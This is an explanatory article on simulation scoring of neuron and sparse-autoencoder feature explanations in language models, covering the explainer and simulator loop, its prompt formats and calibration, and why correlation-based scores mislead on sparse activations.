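# Simulation scoring of neuron and feature explanations, and why its correlation estimates fail on sparse activations

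## Neurons, sparse features and the idea of testing an explanation by prediction

Simulation scoring tests written explanations of the inner parts of a language model. A second language model is given an explanation of one part, such as "fires on the names of weekdays", and uses it to predict how strongly that part will respond to each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. OpenAI published the method in May 2023 and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within months, other groups applied it to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal state in terms of features that are each inactive on almost all text.

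The method belongs to interpretability research, which looks inside a model for things its outputs may not reveal. In its summary of the work, OpenAI gives biased heuristics and deception as examples.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, one layer after another. A neuron is one fixed position in such a list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires.

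Take the sentence "We won't stop here", which GPT-2's tokenizer cuts into five tokens. For an invented unit that fires on "stop" only when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it, the activations might run like this:

| Token | We | won | 't | stop | here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A good explanation of the unit has to account for this row of numbers, and for the rows that other sentences produce.

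Real neurons are seldom this simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. No short phrase covers everything it fires on, so an explanation of it can fail even if the explainer made no mistake.

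One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because otherwise the combinations interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to recover the separate concepts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a simple version. It takes the vector $x$ of a model's internal values at one token and computes

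$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix, $b$ is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $c$ is the activation of one feature. The vector $\hat{x}$ is the network's reconstruction of $x$ from whichever features are active. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

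The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The right-hand term grows with the total activation of the features, so training pushes most entries of $c$ to zero, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks on a layer of 512 neurons and mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features. A feature, like a neuron, gives one number per token, and "unit" can mean either.

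How often a unit fires matters a great deal for scoring. A unit's density is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which its activation is above zero. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from GPT-2 small with the explanation "instances of the word 'stop' in various contexts" and a density of 0.010 percent, or one token in ten thousand. Its dashboard covers 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, and at that density the feature fires roughly 300 times across them.

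Some features are far rarer. Of the 4,096 that Bricken and colleagues studied, 292 were active on fewer than one in a million examples, and 168 were active on none of 100 million. (They left both groups out of their later analysis.)

A feature with a clear meaning can still fire weakly on tokens that don't fit that meaning. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25 percent where the feature is barely active and 98 percent where its activation exceeds 5. Whether "Arabic script" is a good explanation therefore depends partly on how much the weak activations should count.

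### The explainer and the simulator

The loop that produces and tests explanations comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It involves three models: the subject model, whose units are under study, and two larger models called the explainer and the simulator. The steps are these:

1. The subject model processes a large collection of text excerpts, and the researchers record the unit's activation on every token. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts and used the 20 with the highest activations for the explanation step.
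2. The explainer, GPT-4 in the original work, receives strongly activating excerpts with their activations and writes a short explanation. The Decoder quotes one: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
3. The simulator, again GPT-4, receives the explanation and a text without the true activations. It outputs a predicted activation for each token.
4. The researchers correlate the predicted activations with the true ones. The result is the simulation score.

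OpenAI points out that manual inspection of neurons does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, which is one reason to automate it. Even GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. An explanation can fit the few excerpts it was based on and still be wrong about other text. A prediction test can detect this, whereas asking a language model to rate the explanation's plausibility might not. The test also produces a score, which researchers can use to compare layers and explainers and to check whether a change to the procedure helps. For example, OpenAI reports that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own explanations and then used the activations to revise those explanations.

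Some explanations might predict well yet mean nothing to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht note that Bills and colleagues checked this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

Bills and colleagues also used a stricter test called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, ran the rest of the subject model, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. A score of 1 means that the outputs do not change at all. A score of 0 means that they change as much as they would if the neuron were fixed at its average activation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so according to Atkinson and Feucht, the paper relies mostly on correlation, which takes less and was found to be a reasonable proxy. But correlation only tests whether an explanation predicts when a neuron fires. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on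 periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and correlation cannot distinguish between the two.

OpenAI says that the vast majority of its explanations score poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In layer 10 of the subject model, the average neuron scored 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht. Bills and colleagues then looked for better units in the same layer by starting from random combinations of neurons and repeatedly adjusting each one to raise its simulation score. The average reached 0.718. Some of that gain was to be expected because the procedure optimised the same score it reported, but the result still suggested that combinations of neurons might be easier to explain than individual neurons.

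Sparse autoencoders produce such combinations without optimising for the score, and two groups used the loop to score them. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues chose it because it could handle the thousands of features in their dictionaries. They kept GPT-4 as the explainer and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. In October, Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude for both roles and replaced the usual coefficient with Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the values. Both groups found that features scored better than neurons or other baselines, though Cunningham and colleagues saw only a minimal advantage in the last layer of their model.

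Bills and colleagues used the score to rate explanations. Cunningham and colleagues called it the feature's interpretability score and used it to compare whole dictionaries. But a low score can come from a muddled feature, a poor explanation of a clear feature, or a simulator that uses a good explanation badly, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

Researchers still use this loop. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat simulation scoring as the established measure of SAE explanations and then propose alternatives. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes almost the same protocol as Cunningham and colleagues, and *Beyond Top Activations* applies simulation with correlation scoring to image models.

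### Correlation, precision and recall

The Pearson correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that one list is an exact straight-line function of the other, with a positive slope, and a value near 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. Write $a_i$ for the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ for the simulated one, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ for their averages. Then

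$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Suppose that a simulator has the explanation "the word stop" and predicts activations for "We won't stop here". It puts most of its weight on the right token and a little on the two neighbours. Both lists have an average of 2:

| Token | True | Simulated | True minus average | Simulated minus average | Product |
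|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| won | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 't | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| here | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 40. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the true values and 24 for the simulated ones, so $r = 40/\sqrt{80 \times 24} \approx 0.91$. Halving all the predictions would not change this value, because correlation does not depend on the scale of either list. With the explanation "negations", a simulator might instead predict 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, and the correlation would be about −0.41. If a simulator predicts the same number everywhere, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Bricken and colleagues saw this mostly when Claude predicted all zeros, and they scored such cases as zero.

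Another way to judge an explanation is to ignore how strongly a unit fires and ask only whether it fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all the strings it describes and on no others. Two kinds of mistake are then possible, and each has its own measure:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{predicted firings that are real}}{\text{all predicted firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real firings that the explanation predicts}}{\text{all real firings}}$$

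The standard example comes from a neuron that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, found during the original project. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes it as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools for this work, retold the example with "don't" and "won't" and described two ways of explaining the neuron incorrectly.

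In a hypothetical text, "stop" occurs 100 times, six after "don't", four after "won't" and 90 elsewhere. The unit fires ten times.

| Explanation | Predicted firings | Real firings among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The explanation "stop" predicts every firing of the unit, but nine out of ten of the firings it predicts don't happen. Anyone who relied on it would think the unit detects a common word, when it detects something much more specific.

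The simulation score can reveal that "stop" is too broad an explanation only if the text contains a "stop" on which the neuron doesn't fire. On "We won't stop here", a flawless simulator would make the same predictions from "stop" as from the exact explanation, and both would get a correlation of 1. On "We won't stop at the bus stop", the broad explanation also predicts a firing on the last token, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a correlation of about 0.65. Gao and colleagues argue that the score of Bills and colleagues depends disproportionately on recall, and report that an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly for the neuron. They expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

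Scores in the middle of the range are even harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one dictionary with their explanations. One explanation, the letter "W" and words beginning with "w", scored 0.55. Another, the number 5 with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns, scored 0.57. A third, legal terms and court cases, scored 0.19. The score of 0.55 is compatible with a feature that fires on nearly every word beginning with "w" at strengths the simulator predicted badly, but also with one that fires on only a few of those words, in which case the explanation is too broad.

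## How a language model predicts activations from an explanation

Language models are built to continue a text, but a simulator has to assign a number to every token of an existing text. William Saunders of OpenAI devised the first way of doing this, according to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues. OpenAI's released code contains the original simulator and several later variants.

### The prompt and the 0-to-10 scale

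One neuron's activations might peak at 4 and another's at 40. To show examples of different neurons in one prompt, the code divides each neuron's activations by the largest one in its example texts and converts the results to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Negative activations become 0. For example, a neuron with the explanation "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'" peaks at 4.24 on the last piece of "reappearing", and that activation becomes 10. An activation of 0.44 on a quotation mark becomes 1, since 10 × 0.44 / 4.24 is about 1.04.

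The original prompt has four parts:

1. An instruction explains the task and the 0-to-10 scale. It adds that "unknown" stands for an unknown activation and that most activations will be 0.
2. Three worked examples follow, each with an explanation and two short texts. Every token in these texts has its own line, with a tab and an activation after it.
3. Next comes the explanation under test, in the same form as the explanations in the examples.
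4. The text under test comes last, in the same layout, but with the word "unknown" in place of every activation.

The examples show the simulator the layout, but they may also affect how often it predicts firing. In their six texts, 21 of the 146 tokens (about 14 percent) have an activation above zero, whereas the "stop" feature from Neuronpedia fires on 0.010 percent of tokens. All six texts contain some firing, although a sparse feature is normally inactive. Only the prompt's remark that most activations will be 0 prepares the simulator for a text with no firing.

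### From token probabilities to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text, even when it is only reading the text. The code sends the prompt, requests no new text, and asks for the 15 most probable tokens at every position. It then uses the results from the slots where activations would appear. The prompt has "unknown" in each slot, but the results show which numbers the model assigned high probability there.

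This works only if the model still predicts a number after a long run of "unknown". The examples encourage this because five of the six texts start with "unknown" activations and switch to numbers for the rest. The switch comes at the eleventh token in one text and at the fourth in another, so the model learns that a number could appear at any point.

The code keeps only the candidates that are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and averages them, weighted by probability. If $p_i(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ in slot $i$, the prediction is

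$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k k \, p_i(k)}{\sum_k p_i(k)}$$

Suppose that in one slot the model gives "unknown" a probability of 80 percent, "0" 2 percent, "1" 14 percent and "2" 4 percent. The probabilities of the three numbers add up to 20 percent. Dividing each by that total gives 10 percent for 0, 70 percent for 1 and 20 percent for 2, so the predicted activation is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

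With invented probabilities, a whole text might look like this:

| Token | Entry in the prompt | Number probabilities after rescaling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | unknown | 0: 100% | 0 |
| won | unknown | 0: 95%, 1: 5% | 0.05 |
| 't | unknown | 0: 10%, 1: 70%, 2: 20% | 1.1 |
| stop | unknown | 7: 20%, 8: 50%, 9: 30% | 8.1 |
| here | unknown | 0: 90%, 1: 10% | 0.1 |

The simulator's prediction is the average of its probability distribution over activation values, so it combines the probability that the unit fires with how strongly it would fire. A simulator that puts all its probability on 1 and one that puts 90 percent on 0 and 10 percent on 10 both predict 1.0. The code stores the full distribution, but the simulation score uses only the average.

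### One request per text or one per token

OpenAI calls this method all-at-once simulation because one request covers a whole text and the model generates nothing. The code also offers token-by-token simulation, which sends a separate request for each token. Each request repeats the instruction and examples, then gives the explanation and the text up to that token, and asks for the token's activation. The model answers with a single token, and the code averages the candidate numbers as before.

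*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of OpenAI's excerpts as 64 tokens. Using a separate request for each token therefore takes 64 requests per excerpt instead of one, each with its own copy of the examples. But the simulator receives the text under test as ordinary prose, without a tab and "unknown" after every token. Lee and colleagues criticize the similar layout of OpenAI's explainer prompt, which is hard for a human to follow and takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text.

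With either method, the simulator predicts an activation from the token itself and the text before it. In token-by-token simulation, the code cuts the text off after the token. All-at-once simulation doesn't need this step, because the model computes its probabilities at each position only from the text before that position.

This restriction is reasonable because GPT-2 also processes text from left to right. When GPT-2 processes "won" in "We won't stop here", it has no access to "stop", so a neuron's activation on "won" cannot depend on it. But the explainer receives whole excerpts, and it might write an explanation such as "words that come before 'stop'". A simulator that has only processed "We won" can do little more than guess whether "stop" will follow.

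Neither method shows the simulator its own earlier predictions, so it may rate one "stop" at 8 and the next one differently.

### Calibration to real activations

The explanation doesn't include the neuron's peak activation, which could be 4 or 40, so the simulator's 0-to-10 scale has no fixed relation to the neuron's units. Calibration fits a function that converts simulated values into those units. If the function is $f(x) = x/2$, the prediction of 1.1 becomes 0.55.

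Ablation scoring needs this step because it puts simulated activations into the subject model in place of the real ones. Some other measures of fit also depend on the scale. One measure in OpenAI's code is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |a_i - s_i|}{\text{average of } |a_i|}$$

For "We won't stop here", the true activations were 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and one simulator predicted 0, 0, 2, 6, 2. The average absolute error is 1.6 and the average true activation is 2, so this measure gives 1 − 1.6/2 = 0.2. Halving the predictions lowers it to 0.1 but does not change the correlation.

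A linear calibration with a positive slope never changes the correlation. Replace every prediction $s_i$ with $\alpha s_i + \beta$. The average becomes $\alpha \bar{s} + \beta$, so each deviation from the average becomes $\alpha(s_i - \bar{s})$ and $\beta$ drops out. The new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{\alpha \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{|\alpha| \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

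When the slope $\alpha$ is positive, it cancels and $r' = r$. A negative slope reverses the sign of the score, and a slope of zero leaves it undefined. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, proves the general statement and concludes that OpenAI's calibration leaves the score unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive.

Other conversions can change the score even if they keep the predictions in the same order. Squaring 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 gives 0, 0, 4, 36, 4, which raises the correlation from 0.91 to 0.99. A linear conversion can also change the score if its slope and offset differ between texts. The correlation within each text would stay the same, but the correlation across all tokens could change.

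### Simulators that write out numbers

Many commercial models do not give users the probabilities of candidate tokens. For this reason, Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator instead of GPT-4. When OpenAI's production interface stopped returning these probabilities, the company's researchers added a simulator that works without them.

This simulator receives the explanation and the full text, followed by a list of the tokens with blank activations. It repeats the list with the blanks filled in. The code sets the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable next token.

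Reading a single written number discards the rest of the distribution. For the slot with 10 percent on 0, 70 percent on 1 and 20 percent on 2, the result is 1 instead of 1.1, a negligible difference. The difference is much larger if it is unclear whether a particular "stop" counts and the simulator puts 60 percent on 0 and 40 percent on 10. The written number would then be 0, while the average would be 4. Written numbers therefore remove many small predictions on tokens where the unit is silent, but they can also remove a firing to which the simulator gave a probability slightly below half.

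The simulator also has different information. Its input includes the full text before it rates the first token, so its rating of "won" can depend on "stop", which comes later. Each rating can also depend on the numbers the simulator has already written. Scores from the two kinds of simulator are therefore not strictly comparable, even if both use the same language model.

Some simulators choose from fewer levels. In OpenAI's code for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, the simulator predicts only whether a pair of tokens is strong. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen strong pair receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen weak one. Chen uses Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed answer options instead of generating text. The prediction is the average over the options,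 weighted by those probabilities. Linear changes of scale don't affect correlation, so counting "none", "weak" and "strong" as 0, 1 and 2 gives the same score as counting them as 0, 5 and 10, but counting them as 0, 1 and 10 could give a different one.

### Simulators trained for the task

Even all-at-once simulation was too slow for the research lab Transluce, which wanted to compare many candidate explanations for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that it was slow because a model has to be large to learn the task only from a prompt, and because the tabs and "unknown" entries make the prompt long.

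They instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations. Its input is just the explanation and the plain text, without worked examples or placeholders. At each token, it outputs an activation from 0 to 10 rather than a prediction of the next token. For instance, given an explanation about due dates and deadlines and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", it would produce one number for each of the eight tokens.

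Training such a simulator ideally takes accurate explanations paired with real activations, but accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand. Choi and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. They took 2,109 neurons and considered their positive and negative activations separately, which gave 4,218 sets of 25 texts. They paired each text with a randomly chosen explanation from the candidates for that neuron. Many of these explanations were presumably poor.
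2. They used the resulting simulator to score the candidate explanations for another 2,000 neurons. A second simulator then learned from the best-scoring explanation for each.

The second simulator learns from cleaner data, but it may also inherit the first simulator's biases. For example, if the first simulator handles lists of words better than abstract descriptions, the second simulator's training data will contain more lists.

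A trained simulator can also learn patterns in the texts that are unrelated to the explanation. Chen trained a small scorer on text snippets stored by Neuronpedia, then trained the same architecture without explanations. The second scorer reached 83 percent of the first one's score on held-out snippets. Transluce's simulator may not have the same weakness, since the models and texts differ, but this result shows that fine-tuned simulators should be tested with missing or shuffled explanations.

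### When the output cannot be read

Converting the simulator's output into a list of predictions can introduce several errors, some of which come from tokenization.

If the subject model and the simulator use different tokenizers, the simulator's tokenizer can split one of the subject model's tokens into several pieces. The code rejoins the pieces and uses the slot after the last one. The prompt puts each token on a new line, so when the token is itself a line break, the two breaks can merge into one token. The original token then no longer appears separately in the simulator's input, and the code enters a prediction of 0. For a unit that fires on line breaks, this could erase the predictions that matter. Similarly, a token that is itself a tab can merge with the tab before its activation, which makes the slot hard to find.

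The code can also misread the probabilities. If none of the 15 most probable candidates is a number from 0 to 10, the code again enters 0, which looks the same as a confident prediction of 0. If exactly one candidate is such a number, rescaling gives it all the weight, so a "10" with a probability of 0.1 percent would become a prediction of 10. The worked examples should make this rare. The formula also assumes that "10" is a single token. If a simulator's tokenizer split it into "1" and "0", the code would count a prediction of 10 as 1.

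Simulators that write out numbers have to copy the text faithfully. In OpenAI's first version, a single miscopied token turned the predictions for the whole text into zeros. The later version uses JSON, a data format that models reproduce more reliably, and checks only that the number of entries is right. This check tolerates small copying errors, but if the model skips one token and repeats another, the count still matches and the numbers in between are assigned to the wrong tokens. Invalid JSON still gives zeros for the whole text, and a number outside the range, such as 11, becomes 0.

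In almost all of these cases, the code substitutes zero for a prediction it could not read. How much this affects the score depends on the text. For example, a unit might fire at 10 on one token in each of two five-token texts and stay at zero throughout a third text of the same length. A simulator that predicts every activation correctly has a correlation of 1 over all 15 tokens. If its output for the first text is malformed and the code replaces it with zeros, the correlation falls to 0.68. The same failure on the third text leaves the correlation at 1, because the correct predictions there are all zero. A sparse feature is zero throughout most random texts, so a simulator could fail on many of them without changing the score.

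## The correlation score and the weight of the largest activations

### One correlation over all texts

The evaluation of a unit normally covers several texts. OpenAI's code puts the tokens of all these texts into one long list and computes a single correlation. Write $a_{jt}$ for the true activation on token $t$ of text $j$, and $s_{jt}$ for the simulated one. In the form that Chen gives, the pooled score is

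$$r = \frac{\sum_{j,t} (a_{jt} - \bar{a})(s_{jt} - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j,t} (a_{jt} - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_{j,t} (s_{jt} - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages over every token of every text. The code also stores a separate correlation for each text, but the average of these can be very different from the pooled score. Suppose that a unit's activations are 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 on one text and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 on another. Two simulators might do as follows:

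| Predictions for the strong text | Predictions for the weak text | Average of the two correlations | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The simulator in the top row finds the right token in both texts but predicts the larger activation in the weak text. The correlation within each text is still perfect, because correlation ignores scale, so the mistake shows up only when the texts are pooled. The simulator in the bottom row picks the wrong token in the weak text, but this hardly affects the pooled score because the activation it missed was only 1. A pooled score therefore depends both on telling strong texts from weak ones and on finding the right token within a text.

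Pooling also uses texts on which the unit never fires. Suppose a simulator given the explanation "stop" predicts "We won't stop here" perfectly, then predicts 10 on the "stop" in "The bus will stop soon", where the unit doesn't fire. The correlation for the bus sentence alone is undefined, so an average of per-text correlations would leave it out and stay at 1. The pooled correlation over all ten tokens is 0.67.

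If the unit never activates on any of the texts, the pooled score is undefined too, because every deviation from the average is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A simulator then gets no score, whether it correctly predicts no activation throughout or wrongly predicts activation on every other word. OpenAI's code allows for a missing score, but anyone who averages over many units has to decide how to treat the missing scores. If six units score 0.5 and four have no score, the average is 0.5 without the four and 0.3 if they count as zero.

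### Scale, offset and two other measures

Because correlation ignores the scale and offset of the predictions, a perfect score is no guarantee of correct values.

Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset because it subtracts the averages. Cosine similarity uses the same formula without that step. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the difference on units with known meanings from a model that classifies birds. They scored how well each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 as the best score. When they added 1 to every activation, the score for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table (their text reports an even larger drop), while the score for Pearson correlation stayed at 0.89. They argue that a neuron's average activation has no functional importance, since the next layer can absorb it, so a measure should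 not depend on it.

OpenAI's code computes two further measures that do depend on scale and offset. One is the absolute-deviation measure from the discussion of calibration, which compares the average size of the errors with the average size of the activations. The other is R-squared, which in its usual form is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}$$

It equals 1 for exact predictions and 0 for a simulator that always predicts the average activation, and it can be negative. Neither measure is defined for a unit that never activates, because calculating either would require dividing by zero.

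R-squared is less independent of the correlation than it looks. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe how Bills and colleagues calibrate their predictions for ablation scoring. They replace each $s_i$ with $\alpha s_i + \beta$, where

$$\alpha = r\,\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \beta = \bar{a} - \alpha \bar{s}$$

and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the true and simulated activations. This is the straight line with the smallest squared error, and on the data used to fit it, the remaining squared error is $1 - r^2$ of the original variation. R-squared is then exactly $r^2$. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and all that R-squared adds is a loss of the sign.

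The slope and offset that maximise R-squared don't necessarily maximise the ablation score. When Oikarinen and Weng optimised them directly for the ablation score, average scores rose by roughly 15 to 50 percent, depending on the explanation method. The ranking of the methods did not change.

### Why a few tokens decide the score

Each token enters the correlation through its distance from the average, and the denominator squares that distance. Suppose that a unit's evaluation texts contain 640 tokens, for instance ten texts of 64 tokens. The activation is 50 on one token, 10 on four tokens, 1 on fifteen and 0 on the other 620. The average activation is 105/640, or about 0.16, and the squared distances from it add up to about 2,898:

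| Activation | Number of tokens | Squared distance per token | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2,483.6 | 85.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 96.7 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 620 | 0.03 | 0.6% |

One token out of 640 accounts for almost 86 percent of the variation that the simulator has to predict. Because the average activation is close to zero, each activation's weight is roughly proportional to its square. An activation of 50 counts about as much as 25 activations of 10 or 2,500 activations of 1.

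Suppose a simulator predicts 1 on the strongest token and 0 on everything else. The numerator of the correlation is 50 − 0.16 = 49.84. The squared deviations of the predictions add up to 0.998, so the denominator is $\sqrt{2{,}898 \times 0.998} \approx 53.8$, and the correlation is 0.93. In general, predicting only one token gives a score close to the square root of that token's share of the variation, which here is the square root of 0.857, or about 0.93.

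A different simulator might predict the other nineteen active tokens exactly and miss only the strongest one, an error on one token in 640. The numerator of its correlation is 406.0 and the denominator is 1,090.4, which gives a correlation of 0.37.

The same data show how the measures differ:

| Prediction | Correlation | R-squared | Absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on the strongest token, 0 elsewhere | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
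| The other nineteen exactly, 0 on the strongest | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| The five strongest exactly, 0 elsewhere | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 5 on all twenty active tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.43 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| Every activation halved | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Every activation plus 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | −5.10 |

The simulator that predicts 5 on all twenty active tokens has a precision and recall of 1, yet its correlation is less than half that of the simulator that detects only the strongest token, which has a recall of 0.05. Detecting more of the active tokens can even lower the score. A simulator that predicts the same value for the five strongest tokens has a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.93 for one that detects only the strongest, because predicting the same value for activations of 10 and 50 lowers the correlation more than missing the activations of 10 does.

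The fifteen weak activations barely affect the score here, and a simulator that misses all of them still scores 0.997. If the unit also peaks at 50 in the texts that set OpenAI's 0-to-10 scale, the ideal predictions on that scale would be 10 for the strongest token, 2 for the next four and 0 for everything else. An activation of 1 would correspond to 0.2, which becomes 0 when the code converts it to a whole number.

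Larger false alarms also lower the correlation more, because the denominator contains the squared deviations of the predictions. If a simulator correctly predicts 50 on the strongest token but also predicts 10 on a silent one, the correlation drops only from 0.93 to 0.91. If it predicts 50 on the silent token, the correlation drops to 0.65. A broad explanation therefore lowers the score most when it leads the simulator to predict large activations on the extra tokens.

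R-squared also uses squared errors, so it gives the strongest token similar weight. Absolute deviation weights errors in proportion to their size, and the strongest token makes up 48 percent of the total activation. Using absolute deviation therefore reverses the order of the top two rows in the table. But absolute deviation is very sensitive to small errors on silent tokens. If a simulator predicts all twenty activations exactly but assigns 0.05 to each of the 620 silent tokens, as one that averages over probabilities might, those errors add up to 31 and the score falls from 1 to 0.70. The correlation stays at 1 because the small predictions shift all the silent tokens equally and hardly change their distance from the peak.

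### Rank correlation and the ties at zero

Spearman correlation reduces the influence of a peak by comparing the order of the activations instead of their size. It replaces each value with its position in the sorted list and computes the Pearson correlation of these ranks. The largest activation then has the same rank whether it is 50 or 5,000.

Tied values usually each receive the average of the ranks they occupy. In the example, the 620 silent tokens occupy ranks 1 to 620, so each receives 310.5. The fifteen activations of 1 each receive 628, the four of 10 each receive 637.5, and the strongest token receives 640. Going from silent to an activation of 1 therefore raises a token's rank by 317.5, while going from 1 to 50 raises it by only 12.

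Spearman correlation therefore mainly measures how well the simulator predicts whether the unit fires at all. The simulator that finds only the strongest token scores 0.23, and the one that misses only that token scores 0.97. The one that predicts 5 on all twenty active tokens scores more than 0.999.

These results depend on predictions of exactly zero. A simulator that averages over probabilities might predict 0.01 on one silent token and 0.02 on another. The true activations on silent tokens are tied but the predictions are not, so negligible differences in prediction become differences of hundreds of ranks. Even if the simulator ranks all twenty active tokens above the silent ones and in the correct order, its Spearman correlation is only 0.30, though its Pearson correlation could be practically 1.

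This limit can be calculated. If a share $d$ of the tokens is active and the predictions contain no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation is approximately

$$\sqrt{3d(1-d)}$$

In the example, $d$ is 20/640, which gives a limit of 0.30. For the "stop" feature, with a density of 0.010 percent, the limit on ordinary text would be about 0.017. A simulator that writes whole numbers avoids most of this problem because it predicts 0 on most tokens. Two simulators that make nearly the same predictions can therefore get very different Spearman scores if one predicts exactly 0 where the other predicts small nonzero values.

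Bricken and colleagues used Spearman correlation for sparse features, and according to Oikarinen and colleagues, so did Anthropic's later study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Both studies used texts that included many of the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Such texts have a smaller share of silent tokens than ordinary text, which raises the limit.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether Pearson and Spearman correlation fall when an explanation is made worse, using inputs sampled uniformly from a dataset. They started with labels that record which inputs contain a concept. They removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and added false positive labels until the number of positives doubled to imitate one that is too broad. A score should fall in both cases, and they counted only drops of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to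 1. Averaged over several vision and language settings, Pearson correlation fell for more than 99 percent of units in both tests, while Spearman correlation fell for 64 percent of units when labels were missing and 49 percent when there were extra ones.

They attribute the failure to the large majority of inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. The handling of ties probably contributed. In a simulated version of the test, a unit's activation was 1 when the concept was present and 0 otherwise. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, removing half of the labels lowered the rescaled Pearson correlation by 0.147 and the Spearman correlation by only 0.0006. But the two coefficients are identical when the activations and labels are all zeros and ones and tied values share a rank, so the gap implies that tied values received different ranks. The paper's definition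 assigns ranks from 1 to $n$ and doesn't mention ties.

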